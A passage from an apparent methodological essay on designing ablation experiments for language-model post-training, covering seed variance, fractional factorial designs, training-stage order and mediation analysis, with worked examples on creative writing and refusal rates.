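In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. Accuracy seemed to depend on which training examples they chose, and they spent several weeks trying to fix a problem in their data. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The usual error bar, based on the 1,000 test questions, was only ±3.4 points. But all three models reasoned in Greek equally consistently, so the variation between seeds depends on what is measured.

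A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each of two recipes:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed effect. Verma (2026) calculates in *What Broke & Why* that, when the standard deviation is 5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference takes about 16 runs per recipe for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who wanted a 90% chance, would have needed 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one, both more than their budget allowed.

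These counts depend on an estimate of $\sigma$ that is usually rough. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, estimates that detecting a gap of 0.5 takes 1 to 94 runs, depending on the group and the measure. Its estimates of the spread come from six seeds, and it warns that they are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The spread can also differ between recipes. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the typical standard deviation of a score over three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across base models and post-training methods. A factorial analysis that assumes one $\sigma$ for every cell is therefore an approximation.

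In pretraining, the seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the two in a small model and found that varying either one alone produced nearly as much variation in the final loss as varying both. In post-training, every run can start from identical weights, but shuffling the examples may still change the results noticeably.

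### Running half the combinations

Five factors need 32 recipes and ten need 1,024, so experimenters often run only a balanced subset of them, called a *fractional factorial design*. This saves training runs but makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem known as *aliasing*.

Suppose the company can afford only four models for its three factors. It trains one model with each change alone and one with all three. Suppose also that preference optimization has no effect at all on creative writing, so that the scores are the familiar ones:

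| Reasoning training | Safety fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | 54 |
| Off | On | Off | 58 |
| Off | Off | On | 60 |
| On | On | On | 45 |

The two models with preference optimization average 52.5 and the two without it average 56, so preference optimization appears to lower the average by 3.5 points even though it has no effect. The difference is half the interaction between reasoning training and safety fine-tuning. In these four recipes, preference optimization is on when the other two are both on or both off, and off otherwise, so its main effect is aliased with their interaction. Repeating the four runs would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the two effects.

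With a larger fraction, the effects of interest can be aliased with effects that are less likely to matter. In a *resolution V* design, main effects and two-factor interactions are aliased only with interactions among three or more factors. Interpreting the results then relies on *effect hierarchy*, the principle that effects involving fewer factors tend to be larger. Woods and Lewis write that experiments on physical systems strongly support this principle.

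Nobody knows how well this principle holds for post-training, and a threshold effect is enough to violate it. In the earlier example, the model became flattering only when all three reward changes were present. If we score a flattering model 1 and a candid one 0, all seven effects in the full eight-cell design equal 0.25, including the three-way interaction. Four of the eight recipes include either none of the changes or exactly two, and all four produce candid models. An experimenter who ran only that half of the design would conclude that the changes were harmless.

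### Five changes in sixteen recipes

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied a resolution V design to five changes in the architecture and training of small language models. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, those with one, three or all five changes switched on, using two seeds for each. The outcome was validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a negative effect is an improvement.

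| Switch | Average change in loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their weights for each token | −0.0983 |
| Muon, a different algorithm for updating the weights | −0.0506 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a replacement for attention in six of the eight layers | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalization, which rescales signals inside the model | −0.0194 |
| A gate on the output of each attention layer | +0.0018 |

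Differences larger than about 0.0043 are unlikely to be due to chance, given some assumptions about the noise. Four of the switches clearly helped. The gate did not clearly help, but when Sengupta added it alone to a model with every switch off, the loss fell by 0.019. Someone who tested the gate in the usual way, against a plain baseline, would have adopted it and expected an improvement about as large as the average gain from extra normalization.

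Six of the ten two-factor interactions also exceeded the margin. These were the largest (in the halved convention):

| Interaction | Aliased with | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon and DeltaNet | Gate, normalization and experts | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| Gate and Muon | Normalization, experts and DeltaNet | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| Normalization and experts | Gate, Muon and DeltaNet | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |

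If the aliased three-way interactions are negligible, Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 in models without DeltaNet and by 0.038 in models with it. The gains were still mostly additive, since even the largest interaction was small compared with the main effects of the best switches.

The gate gives some reason to doubt that the higher-order interactions are negligible. If only pairs of switches interacted, its effect on the plain baseline would be its main effect minus its four two-factor interactions. With the first seed's results, that comes to

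$$0.0021 - (0.0108 - 0.0063 - 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007$$

The measured effect was −0.019. The gap is about four times the typical chance difference between runs, so interactions among three or more switches were probably involved, though Sengupta's design can't show which ones.

The second seed gave a more accurate estimate of the noise. With one run per recipe, Sengupta had to estimate it from the spread of the effects themselves, using a method that assumes most effects are close to zero. Many of the effects were real, which inflated the estimate. It gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, about six times the 0.0036 found from the repeated runs. With the larger estimate, only the three biggest main effects could be distinguished from chance.

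The models had about 51.5 million active weights and trained on roughly 300 million tokens, both tiny by current standards. The mixture-of-experts models had three times as many weights in total, which may account for part of their gain. Sengupta did not measure safety or creativity, and all five switches concern pretraining. The method carries over to post-training, as does the warning that a change can help a plain baseline but add almost nothing to a better recipe.

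### An experiment on creative writing

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) partly crosses preference training with reasoning training. It arranges methods for teaching refusals in a two-by-two matrix but fills only three cells: plain SFT, SFT with reasoning, and preference optimization. Without a model that had both reasoning and preference optimization, the researchers could not measure how the two interact.

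An experiment on creativity should train all eight combinations of reasoning training, safety fine-tuning and preference optimization. A half-size version would alias each main effect with a two-factor interaction, and the interactions are a large part of what is in dispute. All the models would start from a base model and receive the same core of ordinary SFT examples, because a model that can't follow a request for a story is a poor baseline. The switches would work like this:

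| Factor | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Examples with written-out reasoning before the answer | The same prompts and answers without the reasoning, plus ordinary examples to match the number of tokens |
| Safety fine-tuning | Refusals of harmful requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble them | The same number of ordinary requests and answers, of similar length |
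| Preference optimization | DPO on a fixed set of response pairs chosen for quality, with none about safety | The same number of training steps spent imitating the preferred responses |

The replacement data keeps the amount of training equal. It also solves a problem that *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats formally for pretraining. The shares of a data mix must add up to one, so raising one share lowers another. If reasoning and safety data each have a fixed-size slot, the experimenter can change what fills one slot without touching the other.

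Turning a change "off" then means replacing it with ordinary training rather than skipping it. Even careful replacements leave some differences. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a reasoning dataset with worked mathematics solutions and acknowledges that the two also differed in content and format. Using the same prompts and answers in both conditions avoids most of this problem, though the ordinary examples added to match the token count remain a difference.

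If the experiment measures creative writing, the safety examples can distort the result, because many story requests begin with "Write". According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), safety data without harmless one-sentence requests such as "Write..." or "Explain..." would pair short requests almost only with refusals. A model trained on such data might refuse story prompts because of their wording, and it would look as if safety training had made creative writing worse. Both versions of the safety slot should therefore contain these harmless requests.

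The same paper shows why the preference pairs should be identical in every cell. Its researchers had the model generate its own responses, and they made a pair from a harmful prompt only if those responses included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. A model that had already had safety fine-tuning would probably produce fewer such pairs, so "preference optimization on" would mean different data in different cells. The stages would also run in a fixed order, although order could be a further factor.

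With three runs per cell, the experiment needs 24 runs. Training all eight recipes from each of three base models, pretrained separately on the same data, would be better than using three seeds on a single base model, which would miss the variation between pretraining runs. That variation can be large. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 small models with the same kind of safety training and attributed 32% of the variation in how often they failed to refuse to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

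Each finished model would write several stories for each of a few hundred prompts. People who don't know which model wrote a story would rate its originality and quality, and a program would measure output diversity. For each outcome, the analyst would average each model's results into one number, leaving 24 numbers for the regression. The experimenters should also count unsafe answers, to check that the safety switch had an effect, and record response length.

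Seven effects on three outcomes make 21 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant even if no training change had any effect. The researchers should name the few effects they care about most before they start, such as the main effect of safety fine-tuning and its interaction with reasoning training. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of about 2.4 points. If it is 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, the effect has to exceed 5 points for the same chance of detection.

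This design would isolate the effect of reasoning training, which Latif and colleagues could not do with Olmo 3's branches. Its results would apply only to the versions of the three treatments it tested. Testing reasoning training by reinforcement learning, for instance, would require a separate factor.

### Cost and small models

For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training takes about nine days per version, so 24 runs would occupy the cluster for around seven months. The experimenters could cut the number of SFT runs from 24 to 12 by using each SFT model for two versions, one with preference optimization and one without. But the two versions would then share any chance variation from SFT. If all the variation arose there, the standard error for the effects of reasoning training and safety fine-tuning would rise from 0.82 to 1.15.

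Companies that only want the best recipe can use methods that need less testing. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for online businesses, which often run many overlapping tests on the same users. The paper cites evidence that interactions between such tests can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. The method samples some of the combinations, predicts the results of the rest, drops the weakest options and uses the remaining budget to test the others. It finds a good combination efficiently but is less suited to attribution, because it collects little data on the options it drops.

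Researchers usually save money by experimenting on small models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that a controlled experiment on a small model measures a real causal effect, but only larger experiments can show whether the effect carries over to larger models.

The evidence is mixed on whether results at one model size hold at another. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven data recipes on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The top two recipes were the same at both sizes but in reverse order, and no recipe moved by more than two ranks. Results were less stable in *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), which tested whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning in Swahili. SFT added 6.4 points at 8 billion weights, 12.0 at 14 billion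 and only 2.0 at 32 billion. Each figure compares just two training runs, so some of the variation may be chance.

The measured effect of a change can also depend on how long the model trains. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, used the same kind of 16-recipe design as Sengupta to study five settings in very short training runs. After two minutes, making the model deeper and making it wider each worsened its predictions by 0.111 bits per byte of text. After ten minutes, the penalty was 0.018 for depth and 0.006 for width. Another setting, which controls how the learning rate falls at the end of training, seemed to matter in the two-minute test with one seed. It had no detectable effect in five- and ten-minute tests with five seeds, though the longer training may explain this as much as the extra seeds do.

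Small experiments can also favor the wrong pretraining data if every recipe uses identical settings, because different datasets work best with different settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports this problem and finds that lowering the learning rate in the small runs made them much better at predicting which data would be best for large, fully tuned models.

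Experiments on small models can miss harm to creative writing. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some tests, models score no better than chance until they have been trained with a large amount of compute. If a small model's stories are all incoherent, no training change can make them much worse, so the experiment will find no harm even if the same change would make a larger model's stories worse.

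A reasonable compromise is to run the full design on the smallest model that writes competent stories and then repeat a few cells on a large one. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) did something similar for a model that calls software tools, tuning the training mix at 8 billion weights and checking at 32 billion that a key effect still went in the expected direction. For the creativity experiment, the large-scale check could cover the four combinations of reasoning training and safety fine-tuning, all with preference optimization. With one run each and a standard deviation of 2 points, the main effects would have a standard error of 2 and the difference of differences a standard error of 4. Those errors would be small enough to confirm main effects as large as the invented company's −9.5 and −5.5, but not its interaction of −7.

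## Does the order of training stages matter?

The order of training stages can matter because each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights that stage $A$ produces from weights $\theta$, a base model $\theta_0$ that goes through $A$ and then $B$ ends up as $B(A(\theta_0))$. The reverse order gives $A(B(\theta_0))$, which can be a different model. The creativity experiment treats each training change as either on or off, so its description of a recipe leaves out the order.

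Suppose the invented company's 45-point model had reasoning training first, and that the reverse order would have scored 50:

| Order | Old release | After one stage | After both | Effect of safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training first | 60 | 54 | 45 | −9 |
| Safety fine-tuning first | 60 | 58 | 50 | −2 |

The interaction between the two changes is still −7 if reasoning training comes first, but only 50 − 54 − 58 + 60 = −2 if safety fine-tuning comes first.

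### How an earlier stage changes a later one

SFT uses the same examples whatever the model does, so an earlier stage can affect it only through the starting weights. DPO also keeps a frozen copy of its starting checkpoint and measures changes in the model against that copy.

Reinforcement learning depends even more on what came before, because the model generates its own training data. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a grader gives each one a reward $r_i$. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

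$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

If a model answers a two-choice question with one option with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$, eight sampled answers all agree with probability $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. That is under 1% when $q$ is 0.5, 17% when it is 0.8 and 66% when it is 0.95. An earlier stage that only raised the probability of the model's most likely answers could therefore remove much of the variation between sampled answers that GRPO learns from.

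### Swapping DPO and GRPO

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tested whether the order of stages matters, using opinion questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. The researchers built 11 training mixtures in which one group supplied from 0% to 100% of the answers. They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) along five paths, all beginning with SFT.

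The models usually exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and the model sided with Democrats on 85% of questions, its *amplification* was 15 points. These are averages over the groupings by party, education and religion:

| Path | All three models | Llama and OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.4 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 17.2 | 15.3 |
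| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 12.2 | 2.1 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | 15.0 | 8.7 |

Amplification was higher with DPO last than with GRPO last in eight of the nine combinations of model and grouping. The researchers conclude that order matters, but swapping DPO and GRPO also changed which method trained on the unbalanced mixture, because only the last stage used it. Earlier stages trained on an even split. The two three-stage paths differ by 8.5 points, but the two-stage paths, which have no order to swap, already differ by 7.7.

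Comparing training paths with the same last stage gives better evidence that earlier stages matter. Adding a balanced DPO stage before GRPO left the models close to neutral, but it changed the amplification from the later GRPO stage. In Llama and OLMo, amplification fell from 12.2 points to 3.8, with a drop in all six combinations. In Qwen, it rose in all three. The researchers suggest that DPO makes models more confident, so they give less varied answers during GRPO. That fits Llama and OLMo, but amplification should then have dropped in Qwen too.

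The size of these effects is uncertain. In the party runs, amplification typically had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 8.7 points between seeds, depending on the model and path. The ranking of the paths may also change if the score uses the model's full probabilities instead of its top answer.

### Undoing an existing preference

The same researchers tested whether later training could remove a preference. For each base model, they made 11 SFT checkpoints with different political leanings, continued along each path, and varied the mixture in the last stage. The table shows how many of the 11 starting checkpoints never reached an even balance under any mixture:

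| Training after the initial SFT | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

With DPO alone or GRPO alone, at most two checkpoints per model failed. The order of the stages made a large difference for OLMo and a small difference in the opposite direction for Qwen.

A second round of SFT with roughly balanced data worked every time, but the SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, so larger updates may explain its success. The three-stage paths also included two rounds of training on the original opinions before the final stage, which was meant to reverse them. This may be why correction was harder on those paths.

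Two models with the same final score can react differently to the same prompt, depending on how the first training stage left them. The researchers took Llama models that favored Democratic answers after two stages and ordered them, in a prompt, to give the Republican answer. The prompt flipped 39% of the Democratic answers in models that the first stage had left neutral, 14% in models it had left favoring Democrats, and 2% in models it had left favoring Republicans.

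### Equal scores, unequal prospects

Mathematics training gives an even sharper example of a stage whose effect depends on its predecessor. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a small model writes answers and a larger teacher model scores every token. They applied the same 200 steps of distillation to differently prepared versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics and science tests:

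| Preparation | Before distillation | After distillation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 29.2% | +10.3 |
| 150 steps of SFT | 33.4% | 35.3% | +1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 38.5% | 28.4% | −10.1 |

Distillation raised the base model's score by 10 points but lowered the reinforcement-trained model's by 10. Reinforcement learning added nearly 20 points, but after distillation the model was no better than one that had skipped reinforcement learning, so the checkpoint scores are also a misleading measure of its effect.

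Models trained in the reverse order, with distillation before reinforcement learning, finished at 38.5% to 43.1%. This is close to a true swap of stages, but each method's training problems changed too, because the preparatory stage always used one set of problems and the final stage another.

Acikgoz and colleagues also compared SFT and distillation as preparation for the same reinforcement learning. The two groups of checkpoints began with similar accuracy, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of reinforcement learning, the SFT group had reached 33.4% to 36.8%, and every distilled checkpoint finished higher. A developer who chose the starting checkpoint by its accuracy could easily have chosen one that finished lower.

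Those ranges cover checkpoints saved at different points in preparation, not repeated runs with new seeds. The ranking was the same for two smaller models, but their distilled versions were already ahead when reinforcement learning began. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also cites evidence against choosing checkpoints by score, since those with higher accuracy after SFT can produce weaker models after identical reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) addresses the same problem.

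### A difference from before post-training

The earlier stage that matters may come before post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of one early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe replies. All six then received the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data.

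| Last pretraining text | Harmful requests refused after SFT | After DPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 points |

After SFT, the safety text seemed to have made no difference to refusals. Its effect appeared only when DPO began to erode them. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO on an arithmetic task. Both models learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and by 6.1 points in the safety-text model.

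Lu and colleagues also varied the order directly by training two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, one with the safety text last and the other with it first. DPO then lowered refusal by about 21 points in the safety-last model and 36 in the safety-first model, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. Both models had seen the same text, so the difference must come from its position or from chance. The gap was consistent across all three sets.

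DPO caused the web-text model's 32-point loss, but about 8 points of that loss depended on the text the model was trained on before SFT. Comparing only the scores before and after DPO would attribute the whole loss to DPO. Answers also became less safe after DPO in both Olmo 3 branches, and the published checkpoints can't show whether different text at the end of pretraining would have changed that.

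The effect may be small in large modern models. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the model's training up to that point. When the researchers added the same amount after 504 billion tokens, the protection fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, which could be chance. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse but had not become better at recognizing harm.

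### Fixing, randomizing or varying the order

Using one fixed order requires the fewest resources and suits a company that has already settled on an order, but the results apply only to that order. Mixing the data from two stages into one avoids having to choose an order, but the resulting model may behave differently from models trained on the stages in either order.

Randomizing the order for each run makes the estimated effects averages over the possible orders, but it also makes them noisier. If half the invented company's runs with both changes score around 45 and half around 50, order alone gives them a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A standard deviation of 2 points between seeds raises the total to about 3.2.

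Varying the order deliberately shows how much it matters, but the number of cells grows quickly. With $k$ optional stages, each of which can be skipped or placed anywhere in the sequence, the number of recipes is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{k!}{(k-j)!}$$

| Optional stages | Recipes if order is fixed | Recipes if order can vary | Orders of the full bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
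| 4 | 16 | 65 | 24 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 | 120 |

Statisticians met this problem in chemistry, where the order of adding reagents can change a reaction. *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2018) traces the statistical work back to a 1995 paper by Van Nostrand, who proposed studying the order of each pair of components. *Order of Addition in Mixture-Amount Experiments* (2024) gives the resulting model:

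$$E(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j<k} \beta_{jk} z_{jk}$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is 1 if stage $j$ comes before stage $k$ and −1 if it comes after, so reversing a pair changes the expected score by $2\beta_{jk}$. The eight stages of Amazon's Rufus-Air could run in 40,320 orders, but this model has only 29 coefficients. This simplification requires a pair's order to have the same effect wherever the other stages fall, which nobody has established for post-training.

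### Which orders are worth testing?

Researchers can rule out many orders in advance, and *Design and analysis for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (2025) develops efficient designs for such cases. For most purposes some SFT should come first, although Olmo 3's RL-Zero models show that skipping it is possible. *ACLArena* (2026) found that models trained on search tasks by reinforcement learning without prior SFT produced fewer answers in a valid format. In the opinion study, the untrained base models chose the first option listed on at least 94.9% of questions in every set, which would have given GRPO little variety to learn from.

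Putting SFT after reinforcement learning also seems unpromising for reasoning. *SRFT* (2025) compared both orders and found that SFT after reinforcement learning gave worse results on every benchmark. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as common practice where a reliable reward is available. But these comparisons concern task performance, and an order that hurts mathematics might still help safety or variety.

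The order of DPO and reinforcement learning is less settled, since OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 used opposite orders. The position of safety fine-tuning is also unsettled. Later training may erode refusals learned early, as DPO did in Lu and colleagues' models. Late safety fine-tuning acts on a model that already reasons, which in the invented example lowered the creative writing score by 9 points instead of 2.

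For the creativity experiment, testing every order of the three optional stages would take 16 cells, or 48 runs with three seeds each. A smaller plan is to run the original eight recipes in one order, with preference optimization last, then repeat the two recipes that include both reasoning training and safety fine-tuning with those two stages swapped. That takes ten cells, or 30 runs, which is six more runs than the original design.

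## How does mediation analysis show the route by which a change acts?

A factorial experiment might show that safety fine-tuning lowers the invented company's reasoning model's creative writing score by 9 points, but not how. The model might refuse more prompts, write shorter stories, or write duller stories of the same length. The company could fix the length with one line in the system prompt, but fixing the dullness might require new training. *Mediation analysis* estimates how much of a change's effect passes through a *mediator*, something the change alters that in turn alters the outcome.

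### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose safety fine-tuning makes the company's model write 300-word stories instead of 800-word ones, and the company can also ask either version for either length. For simplicity, every story has exactly the expected length.

| | 800-word stories | 300-word stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safety fine-tuning** | 54 | 49 |
| **With safety fine-tuning** | 52 | 45 |

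The 54 and the 45 are the scores when each version chooses its own length. Let $x$ be 1 for the version with safety fine-tuning and 0 for the version without it. $M(x)$ is the length that version $x$ chooses, and $Y(x, m)$ is its score when its stories have length $m$. With $E$ for the average over prompts, the standard definitions are:

| Effect | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | $E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$ | 45 − 54 = −9 |
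| Controlled direct effect at length $m$ | $E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)]$ | −2 at 800 words, −4 at 300 |
| Natural direct effect | $E[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]$ | 52 − 54 = −2 |
| Natural indirect effect | $E[Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$ | 49 − 54 = −5 |

A controlled direct effect compares the two versions at one length the experimenter picks. The natural direct effect compares them at the length the old version would have produced for each prompt. The natural indirect effect measures the result of keeping the weights fixed and changing only the length, from what the old version would have produced to what the new version would have produced.

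Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains that controlled and natural direct effects have different uses. A company that plans to require 300-word stories from every model needs the controlled direct effect at 300 words. Attributing an observed drop requires the natural effects, because they depend on the lengths the models actually produce.

The natural effects add up to −7, although the total effect is −9. The missing −2 is an interaction, since safety fine-tuning does more damage in short stories than in long ones. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give two ways to include it:

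$$-9 = \underbrace{(52-54)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(45-52)}_{\text{indirect}} = -2 - 7$$

$$-9 = \underbrace{(45-49)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(49-54)}_{\text{indirect}} = -4 - 5$$

Length explains 78% of the drop by one calculation and 56% by the other. Both are correct, so any claim that a mediator explains some percentage of an effect should include the formula used. The earlier equation for models with a reasoning switch follows the first pattern, adding the effect of reasoning in the trained weights (indirect) to the effect of training on direct answers (direct).

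### What the estimates assume

Researchers often can't set the mediator and have to work with the values that occur. In the simplest case, Pearl shows that they can then calculate the natural effects from ordinary averages:

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_m \bigl[E(Y \mid x{=}1, m) - E(Y \mid x{=}0, m)\bigr]\,P(m \mid x{=}0)$$

$$\text{NIE} = \sum_m E(Y \mid x{=}0, m)\,\bigl[P(m \mid x{=}1) - P(m \mid x{=}0)\bigr]$$

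Estimating the direct effect (NDE) means comparing the two versions' average scores at each story length and weighting each difference by how often the old version writes that length. Estimating the indirect effect (NIE) means calculating how much the old version's overall average would change if it kept its average score at each length but wrote each length as often as the new version does.

These formulas can give wrong answers if something else affects both length and quality. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for health researchers, lists four conditions for natural effects:

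- The treatment and the mediator have no unmeasured common cause.
- The treatment and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
- The mediator and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
- The treatment does not itself affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* points out that random assignment of the treatment guarantees only the two conditions about the treatment's own causes. A controlled ablation does the same for a training change, apart from chance differences between seeds. The other two conditions can still fail. Some prompts lead to stories that are both long and good, but comparing the versions prompt by prompt deals with that. The problem is harder if safety fine-tuning makes the model cautious, and caution makes its stories both shorter and duller. An analyst who ignores caution will then attribute the dullness to length,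 but adjusting for caution removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

Setting the mediator by experiment avoids much of this trouble, but the natural direct effect also depends on $Y(1, M(0))$, the new version's score at the length the old version would have produced. In medicine, measuring this would require observing the same patient both untreated and treated. Robins and colleagues show that the assumptions researchers use instead can be false without any experiment on the treatment and the mediator revealing it, except a valid crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn.

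*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers a crossover design for opinion surveys. The design works only if answering one question doesn't change how people answer the next, so the paper suggests interviewing respondents again weeks later, at extra cost. Language models avoid this problem because an evaluator can give the same prompt to both versions in separate conversations, and answering it doesn't change their weights. The evaluator can record the length of the old version's story, then ask the new version for a story of that length. The main remaining problem is that this request may change more than the story's length.

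### When the mediator is refusal

Suppose a company's old model answers 98% of creative prompts and its answers average 70 points. The new model answers 90%, and its answers average 71. If a refusal scores 0, the overall score falls from 68.6 to 63.9.

Let $A$ be the share of prompts that a model answers, $L$ the average score of its answers, and $S = A \cdot L$ the overall score. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one,

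$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

$$-4.7 = 70 \times (-0.08) + 0.90 \times 1 = -5.6 + 0.9$$

So the new model lost 5.6 points by answering fewer prompts and gained 0.9 from a higher average score on those it answered. The averages of 70 and 71 cover different sets of prompts, so the gain may come from the new model refusing prompts on which the old model did badly, rather than from better writing.

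Out of 100 prompts, suppose the new model refuses eight that the old one answered, and both models answer the other 90. The right split depends on how good the old model's stories were for those eight prompts:

| Old model's average on the eight prompts | Effect of refusing them | Effect of changed writing on the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 58.75 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 70 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 80 | −6.4 | +1.7 |

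In the top row, the new model writes exactly as well as the old one. In the bottom row, it refuses the prompts that had produced the best stories (perhaps dark or violent ones), and its improvement on the rest is nearly twice the formula's estimate. The formula gives the right split only if the refused prompts had produced stories of average quality.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the medical version of this problem, called truncation by death. If a treatment saves frail patients who would otherwise have died, the survivors in the treated group are frailer on average. Comparing quality of life among survivors then makes the treatment look worse than it is. The textbook's solution is to estimate the effect only for patients who would survive with or without the treatment, but doctors can't tell who they are, because each patient is either treated or not.

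Evaluators can see which prompts both models answer and compare the scores on those prompts directly. If a model refuses a prompt only some of the time, evaluators can run that prompt several times to estimate how often. Comparing scores this way still leaves out the stories that the new model would have written for the prompts it refused. Karouzos and colleagues' diversity scores for correct answers have a similar limitation, because the base and final models solved partly different problems.

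### Why mediators do not separate bundled changes

If the company's new release included both reasoning training and safety fine-tuning, this analysis would show how much of the drop came from refusals, but not which change caused them. Someone might still attribute the refusals to safety fine-tuning and the rest of the drop to reasoning training, because safety training teaches models to refuse.

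Robins and colleagues use smoking to show which assumptions would justify such a step. Cigarettes deliver nicotine and other toxins together, and a trial that helps people quit removes both. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, that the other toxins don't affect blood pressure, and that blood pressure and heart attacks have no unmeasured common cause. Then the part of smoking's effect that passes through blood pressure comes from nicotine, and the rest comes from the other toxins. A researcher could use the trial to predict the heart attack rate among smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes before such cigarettes existed. Once they went on sale, a new trial could test the prediction.

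For the company, safety fine-tuning would have to affect the creativity score only through refusals, and reasoning training would have to leave refusals unchanged. Both assumptions are doubtful. Safety fine-tuning could also change the tone of stories, and Latif and colleagues found that just turning reasoning on made Qwen3 models more willing to help with harmful requests. The company could check by building a model with reasoning training alone. But that model is one of those missing from the original table of recipes, so building it would let the company answer much of the attribution question without mediation analysis.

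### A change of style that affected other behavior

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) started from a known change and looked for its side effects. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to write Korean in a plainer style. On 637 test prompts, 97.3% of the original model's answers contained bullet points, and the median answer was at least 1,329 characters long. After supervised fine-tuning on 519 restyled examples, 0.6% of the main style model's answers contained bullet points, and the median answer was 152 characters long.

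Han then measured two behaviors that the training was not meant to change. One was how often the model answers questions it should decline. KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, includes questions about people that the text gives too little information to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". The original model picked a person in 18.6% of 8,139 such questions.

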